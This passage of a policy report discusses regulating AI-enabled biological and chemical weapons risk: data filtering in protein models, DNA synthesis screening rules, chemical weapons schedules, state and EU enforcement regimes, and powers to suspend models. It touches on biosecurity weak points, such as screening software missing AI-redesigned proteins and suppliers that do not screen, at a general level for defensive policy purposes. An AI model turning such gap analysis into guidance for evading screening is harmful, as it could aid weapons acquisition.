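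*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence on how such exclusions work. The researchers trained models of different sizes on protein data with and without viral proteins. The models trained without viral proteins did worse on tasks involving them, while their other abilities were much less affected. The effect was generally stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because those models are more worrying. However, other researchers have found that further training can restore some of the capability Evo 2 lacked, so an exclusion makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

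In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools to work out which tools need attention first. The index rated 57 leading tools by their abilities relevant to misuse and by how easily people could obtain and use them. It put 13 (23%) in the category of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open. A legislature could use an index like this to decide which tools need rules. The legislature would have to pay someone to keep the ratings current and take care in publishing them, because a ranked list of the most misusable tools could also help an attacker.

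A rule could also apply to the data instead of the tools. In early 2026, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and other researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into levels, similar to laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would stay open. Scientists would need approval, and in some cases a secure computing environment, to use the small part most likely to give a model dangerous abilities, such as measurements linking changes in a pathogen's genes to how it behaves.

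This proposal fits the finding that good data may be harder to get than computing power. If people can't easily find the data, they will have more trouble restoring what a developer removed. The proposal works best on unpublished results, because a government can't recall a dataset that thousands of people have copied. Countries would also need to agree on the levels, since data withheld from an American database could appear in a foreign one.

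Congress has so far paid more attention to data theft. Two bills introduced in September 2026 would have the government's cybersecurity agency protect biological data and biotechnology infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. The bills address hacking but don't limit what a developer may train on. The administration's AI Action Plan wants more biological data for science. The administration could provide that data and still restrict the sensitive parts if the agencies that pay for it decided how sensitive each dataset was before releasing it.

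### The scientific case for openness

Scientists have good reasons to want models they can download. A hospital can run one on patient records without sending the records to a company. A laboratory can adapt a model to an organism that no commercial developer cares about, and can repeat an experiment years later with the same model. Researchers in poorer countries can use an open model without the contract or American affiliation that the main trusted-access programmes tend to require.

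Open models also help people who work on safety. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could look for weaknesses, and outsiders could test Evo 2's exclusions only because they could download it. Open models may have considerable medical benefits too. In August 2026, a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute described in *Science* 16 AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses could lead to new treatments, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The team built on the Evo family of models, so excluding human viruses from the training data did not prevent this work.

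These are strong reasons against a general ban, because most models pose too little weapons risk to justify one. They are weaker for a model that still crosses a weapons threshold after experts have tried to retrain it. Its developer could host it first, offer it to vetted scientists and publish the weights later if the danger turned out to be small or defences had improved. Scientists would lose some convenience, and laboratories that can't send their data elsewhere would lose more, but publishing the weights is irreversible and the developer can do it at any time.

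Many of the leading open-weight models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A US duty to filter or to delay publication wouldn't bind these companies when they publish in China. But an attacker still needs physical materials whichever model they use, and sellers can check who is asking for those materials.

### How suppliers screen orders

In synthesis screening, suppliers check both the ordered sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA connected with dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match isn't necessarily suspicious, since a vaccine laboratory has good reason to buy part of a virus, so the supplier has to ask who the customer is and what the work is for. Under the 2024 US framework, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) summarises it, suppliers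 also had to report orders that seemed illegitimate, keep records, protect their information systems and attest that they were doing all this.

Companies began screening nucleic acid orders long before the government required it for any purpose. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily, and several tools are now free. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that many suppliers want screening to be mandatory. Their reasons are commercial as well as public-spirited, because suppliers that screen currently compete with others that save money by not screening.

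Screening software needs updating as design methods improve. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that, in computer tests, the software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. Hindustan Times notes that the researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The researchers told the screening companies before the public, and by the time the paper appeared, the companies had shipped fixes that closed most of the gap.

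The case is a good model for handling such discoveries. It also shows that a supplier with outdated software may comply with a rule and still miss what it should catch. A law should therefore require regular updates and fund tests that look for new gaps.

### The US rules of November 2026

The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but it relied heavily on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, and ASPR, the health department office that hosts the framework, told readers to wait for a new version. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

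The new policy applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another institution. They may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory), only from certified suppliers. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027.

To become certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and send its own testers to try to fool the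 software and the suppliers.

The government enforces the policy through its grants. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. Because the policy ties compliance to federal payments, falsely claiming to comply could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities depend heavily on federal money, so they will probably take these penalties seriously.

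Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but raised concerns, according to a *Science* report relayed by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but he finds some key terms vague, thinks the minimum length leaves a weakness, and expects a great deal of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only within the United States and only to new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require them to.

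The policy's most serious gap is that it doesn't cover buyers without federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers can continue without checking anyone. Agencies should implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no detail or enforcement to support this. A federally funded professor with a registered laboratory and colleagues who would notice something odd will therefore face more checks than an unknown private buyer.

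Some arithmetic shows how much the gap could matter. The funder Sentinel Bio has set goals for 2030, which Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screen and that each of them catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. If the buyer picks a supplier at random, the chance of being caught is

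$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$$

A buyer who needed three such orders, each from a random supplier, would get all three through only about 2% of the time ($0.28^3$). But a buyer who knew which suppliers don't screen would get all three through every time. This is why Sentinel Bio also wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Universal screening would be much safer than relying on that uncertainty.

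Bills in both chambers would extend screening to the whole US market. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Senate bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. Suppliers would screen every order, verify every customer and have a way to spot suspicious patterns across companies without revealing customers' secrets. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills early in 2027 and to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. A statute would also last longer than the November policy, which a later president can revise and makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding".

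The bills have unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, published in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA signed too, which matters because it is convenient for AI companies to ask for rules on another industry. Screening also protects against misuse of models that none of the signatories control.

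California is considering its own screening law, Assembly Bill 1864. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, credits the state for acting but prefers one federal standard with audits and penalties, because buyers can easily avoid a single state's rules. The bill regulates DNA sellers rather than AI, so a federal law that blocked only state AI laws would probably not affect it, and the state could still act on screening even if it lost its power over AI developers.

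A US law would not bind a foreign supplier with no American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the US market could persuade many foreign suppliers to screen anyway, and compares similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Border checks are a weak backup. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* explains that officers can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it.

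### Chemical lists and new compounds

Governments have had binding controls on chemicals since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. The convention has 193 member countries and sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules.

| Schedule | What it covers | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals developed as weapons, and close precursors, with little or no peaceful use | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as medicine and protection |
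| 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors that industry uses in moderate amounts | Declarations and inspections above set quantities; no trade with countries outside the convention |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities but that could also serve as weapons or precursors | Declarations by plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year; assurances about use when exported outside the convention |

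The quantities that plants have to declare make sense for detecting a state programme, but a small group might need far less, so other controls have to cover smaller purchases. More than 40 countries coordinate their export licences for precursors through an informal arrangement, the Australia Group. Its members also require a licence for an unlisted chemical if the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned, that the buyer may want it for a weapon.

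Controls inside a country depend on its laws, which can lapse. In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme required high-risk sites to secure dangerous chemicals and check their staff against a terrorism database. It expired in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it in time, although hardly anyone had argued that these sites should be less secure. Whoever writes a carve-out should avoid giving its chemical safeguards an expiry date, because Congress might again fail to renew them in time.

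Fixed lists of controlled chemicals tend to lag behind new ones. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent that was not on any schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member countries agreed to add its chemical family in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. The convention's general ban already prohibited using the chemical, but the routine duties to declare it and license trade in it did not yet apply.

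AI makes it harder to control dangerous chemicals by listing them individually. At one molecule a day, officials would need 82 years to assess 30,000 candidates from a drug-discovery model. They wouldn't need to list them all, because most would probably be impossible to make, unstable or less toxic than the model predicted. But officials have no quick way to identify the few that matter, and publishing a list of the worst would help an attacker choose what to make.

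Listing precursors helps when a new compound needs an ingredient that governments already control, but not when the ingredients are ordinary industrial chemicals, which governments can't restrict without obstructing thousands of businesses. Regulators can widen the lists by describing families of related structures instead of single compounds, as some entries in the schedules already do, though a broad family may include useful medicines and pesticides. Suppliers could also use software to compare unlisted compounds with known dangerous families and send close matches to a chemist. The chemist would need to know who the customer is and what the compound is for, as a DNA supplier does.

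## Enforcing the carve-out

A duty to test models or block weapons requests achieves little if nobody notices when a developer ignores it. A legislator comparing regimes has to ask who checks on the developer, what those people may see and order, and what the penalties are for a breach.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can approve a risky deal on conditions. By law, these conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Applied to a weapons safeguard, this standard roughly means that the safeguard would reduce the risk if the developer followed it, an outsider can confirm it exists and keep checking on it, and someone can compel compliance or punish a developer that abandons it.

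### The White House Accord

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS official applies this test to the Accord and finds nothing in the one-page document that legally compels the six companies to change. In the Accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" have four layers of controls and audits. Government lawyers would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show that a company had broken such a statement. The word "will" appears only near the end, in the companies' one firm commitment, which is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

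The Accord could still have some effect, because it covers biosecurity and chemical threats and a good external auditor might catch a broken safeguard. The deadlines the Super Intelligence Force set in December make compliance slightly easier to verify, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. It is much harder to find out whether the auditor saw the weapons tests. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, and that developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

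The Accord fails on enforcement. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might face a legal case for deceiving customers, but one that openly dismissed its auditor would face only criticism. The former official also points out that the companies still have the same commercial reasons to keep making their models more capable.

### Three state laws

The laws in California, New York and Illinois are stronger, mainly because an attorney general can take a developer to court. The table compares them with the Accord and the European rules.

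| Regime | Start | Outside audit | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Yes, but voluntary | None | None |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | None required | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | None required | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
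| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Every year, for large developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | No yearly audit, but the code of practice generally expects outside evaluation | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

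California officials can see fairly little. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Every three months, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must justify the redactions and keep the redacted information for five years. The law gives officials no general right to read that information or test the model.

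An official who suspected that a weapons test had gone badly would therefore depend heavily on employees. SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who successfully sues over retaliation can recover legal fees.

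New York has put more thought into who checks compliance. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for its running costs, so its budget depends less on the legislature. The department can also require more reporting, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An early version of the bill required third-party audits, but legislators removed them. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

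A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs to operate a frontier model in New York. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

The states also count their reporting deadlines from different points. California's 15 days start when an incident is discovered, so a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished its internal investigation. New York's 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the same rule in Illinois. New York's rule suits a weapons carve-out better, because a warning to other developers becomes less useful with each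 day of delay. It would still need a broader definition of an incident, since these laws mostly require reports only after someone has been hurt.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents in New York too, but the section on fines covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53's fines the same way. A well-funded start-up could therefore miss a reporting deadline in either state without risking these fines, even though its model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

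### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the yearly audit as the first of its kind in US law. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and must give the state the report itself on request.

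This improves verification, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient to keep the contract. The state could reduce this problem by assigning auditors or limiting how many consecutive years a firm may serve.

The audits also start late and happen only once a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that they begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. At Anthropic's recent pace of about ten major models a year, a yearly audit would examine most models long after their release. It could catch a company that habitually cut corners on safety, but someone else would have to check each dangerous model before release.

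Illinois and New York also have a sensible way to avoid duplicating federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois agency must designate federal requirements on incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Following the federal rule can then count as following the state's. New York's office may likewise designate federal standards for incident reports. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard must still send copies to the state, and breaking that standard also breaks New York law.

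Under clauses like these, the state duty gives way only once an equivalent federal duty exists. Congress could write the same condition into a preemption clause.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has the strongest powers in this comparison. Under the AI Act, it can demand a developer's documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The evaluators can get access to the model through the developer's systems, or to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to add safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

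On paper, these rules meet all four parts of the CFIUS test, though they meet the first only roughly because the duties leave much to judgement. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, so there is little experience to draw on. Its evaluations also depend on staff who understand chemical and biological weapons, and much of that knowledge is in national defence laboratories. Recall is useful for a hosted model but achieves almost nothing once a model's weights have been published.

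### What a breach costs

Suppose that a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue breaks one duty and receives the largest possible fine. In California that is $1 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* confirms. In Europe, 3% of revenue is far above the €15 million minimum, so the fine would be

$$0.03 \times \$20 \text{ billion} = \$600 \text{ million}$$

or 600 times as much. The company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes and $600 million in about 11 days.

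A purely commercial developer would compare the expected fine with what it saves by breaking the rule. If finishing a weapons test properly caused a delay costing $50 million, the developer would save money by skipping the test under the Californian rule, even if it was certain to be caught. Under the European rule, it would save money only if the chance of receiving the maximum fine was below 50/600, or about 8%.

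Real fines are usually lower than the maximum. California scales them to the severity of the violation, and the Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. But one failure may involve several violations, and a company caught skipping a weapons test would probably also lose customers and staff. Those losses may well deter a large developer more than SB 53 does, but this deterrent depends on the public finding out and is weaker for a company with little reputation to lose.

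A carve-out could link fines to revenue, as Europe does, and add a daily fine until the company fixes the problem. Neither would help much if regulators rarely detected breaches. In the example above, raising the chance of a fine from 5% to 10% is enough to make the test worth doing under the European rule, and the legislature can often do that by paying for more testers.

### Who has the capacity to test

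In the United States, most of those testers would work for CAISSI. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so CAISSI could pay for about five such trials a year if it did nothing else. A trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success would cost well over half the budget.

The centre also lacks a permanent head. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has been acting director since. CAISSI has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI had already called on policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

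CAISSI is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

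Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Both could happen, and the halt in publications makes it hard for outsiders to know whether either has. Congress could lower the risk of political interference by giving the centre's head a fixed term, sending weapons findings to the intelligence committees as well as the White House, and requiring a public summary that leaves out the dangerous details.

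Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies have their own evaluators. For chemical and biological weapons, its role is fairly clear, because the government has classified information about what makes a weapon work that few private auditors can see. It can also check the quality of the auditors' tests. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, says that testers of AI agents have to examine every step an agent took, because the final result can look correct even when the agent made a serious mistake on the way. This takes far more work than marking answers, so a small centre will fall further behind as agents become more common.

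The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's. It tests the most advanced models for their abilities and the risk of misuse, but it cannot force a developer to hand one over. Its access to American models also depends on the US government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October.

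The reversal also benefits the United States, because British testers can find a dangerous ability that an underfunded American centre would have missed. But the administration made this request informally and can make it again. A US carve-out could state that developers may share unreleased models with named allied institutes under agreed security rules.

### What criminal law reaches

Some protection would survive even if every AI law disappeared. Federal law makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A similar statute on chemical weapons also covers anyone who helps another person break it. Both statutes apply whether the offender learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. They also cover attempts and conspiracies, so police can step in long before an attack.

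Another statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing they intend to use it for a violent crime. This could apply to a person who built a service to help attackers.

Guilt under these laws depends on what a person knew and intended. A developer that releases a dangerous model without testing it or knowing who is using it has probably committed none of these crimes, however careless it was. The statutes do not require a developer to test a model, secure its weights, block a request or report a suspicious user. They also don't cover a scientist whose dangerous research has a peaceful purpose, so they would have been little help in Anthropic's five cases, where nobody could establish intent and the scientists worked abroad.

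In 2014 the Supreme Court further limited the chemical statute by holding that it did not apply to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and letterbox. The Court found that Congress had not clearly meant to turn local assaults into chemical weapons crimes. State law can deal with such cases. A larger attack would still fall under the federal statute, but cases in between may be disputed.

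Relying on criminal law alone could discourage monitoring. If a company reviews its logs and finds a user building a weapon, it has to act, because continuing to serve that user could make it an accomplice. A company that never looks faces less legal risk. Courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge, but prosecutors would struggle to prove deliberate avoidance against a company that had never built a monitoring system. A duty to monitor removes the incentive not to look.

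The Justice Department's new task force makes prosecution better organised but creates no new crimes or duties. According to the law firm Bracewell, its functions include preventing conflicts between the work of the department's own branches and the US Attorneys' Offices, recommending enforcement priorities and being the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division, who would be needed in a weapons case. The task force could make the misuse of AI for weapons a priority, though its founding memorandum does not single this out.

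The task force has asked prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. Prosecutors don't appear to need its approval, but the extra step may slow them down and give a company's lawyers another office to lobby. In an urgent weapons case, the FBI should be able to act first and notify the task force afterwards.

The task force may help a carve-out most through its planned guidance on how prosecutors judge a company's compliance measures. If the guidance gave companies credit for working classifiers and timely reports, they would have a reason to maintain both. But the guidance would matter mainly to companies that expected an investigation, and the task force is also meant to promote proposals that avoid "burdensome regulation".

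Prosecutors also need to hear about a plot in time. The Super Intelligence Force has demanded that developers report incidents, and its leaders warned in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the reporting system. But without a statute, companies have no legal deadline for reporting, and officials who wanted to punish a late report would need another legal power to do so.

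### Who may block a model

Officials did find such a power in June, when they used export controls against Anthropic over cyber capabilities. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access to two models stopped on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and users got the models back the next day. The open question is what limits Congress should put on this power.

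In September, the Senate came close to a proposal that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

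Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Cruz said the work was about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which is close to a weapons carve-out. But the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and on 29 September Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

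Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before the government could suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the pay did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, and the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could halt a model independently, which would apparently prevent a repeat of what happened in June.

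A developer has an interest in making itself hard to shut down. In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft law "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government itself suspend a model. Press accounts of the draft's triggers mention biological weapons but not chemical ones, and a carve-out should name both.

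The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best case for strict limits. It argues that a president who can shut down AI models at will can also punish a company whose politics or products he dislikes, and it cites the administration's treatment of Anthropic as evidence. Cato wants Congress to name one responsible agency, set a clear threshold for action and require the government to prove its case to a judge before any shutdown. It accepts that this will slow the response to an emergency but notes that courts can speed up urgent cases. The limits would bind any president, so they could appeal to both Democrats who distrust Trump and Republicans who fear his successor.

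The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is less clear than it looks, although Cato cites it as the right kind of rule because it leaves few grey areas.

The number is exact, but a judge would have to predict whether a model will contribute to that many deaths, and honest experts could disagree widely about this. Anthropic's draft also requires the danger to be imminent, which creates another problem. A model might help someone through a year-long project, and the government couldn't show until the end that an attack was about to happen.

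Congress could make the trigger a missing safeguard, which is easier to prove than a future catastrophe. The government would still have to prove its case, as Cato wants, but a judge could settle the factual questions in a day: whether the developer ran the required weapons tests, whether the model crossed the threshold the developer had filed beforehand, and whether the required classifier is switched on. Officials would also find it harder to use such a rule against a company they disliked, because a developer that had run the tests and kept its safeguards on could show that it had.

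The order could also be narrow. If the problem is a hosted model's answers about biology, a judge could order the company to restrict those answers and leave other users' access alone. This would cost the company much less than the June shutdown did, so a judge might grant it sooner and the company might contest it less.

Requiring a judge's approval adds little delay for a hosted model, since the developer can change the model within hours of an order. For open weights, an order that arrives after publication is too late. A rule could therefore require the developer of a model above the weapons threshold to file its test results a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, before publishing the weights. Officials who objected would have that long to persuade a judge. If they had not done so by then, the developer could publish.
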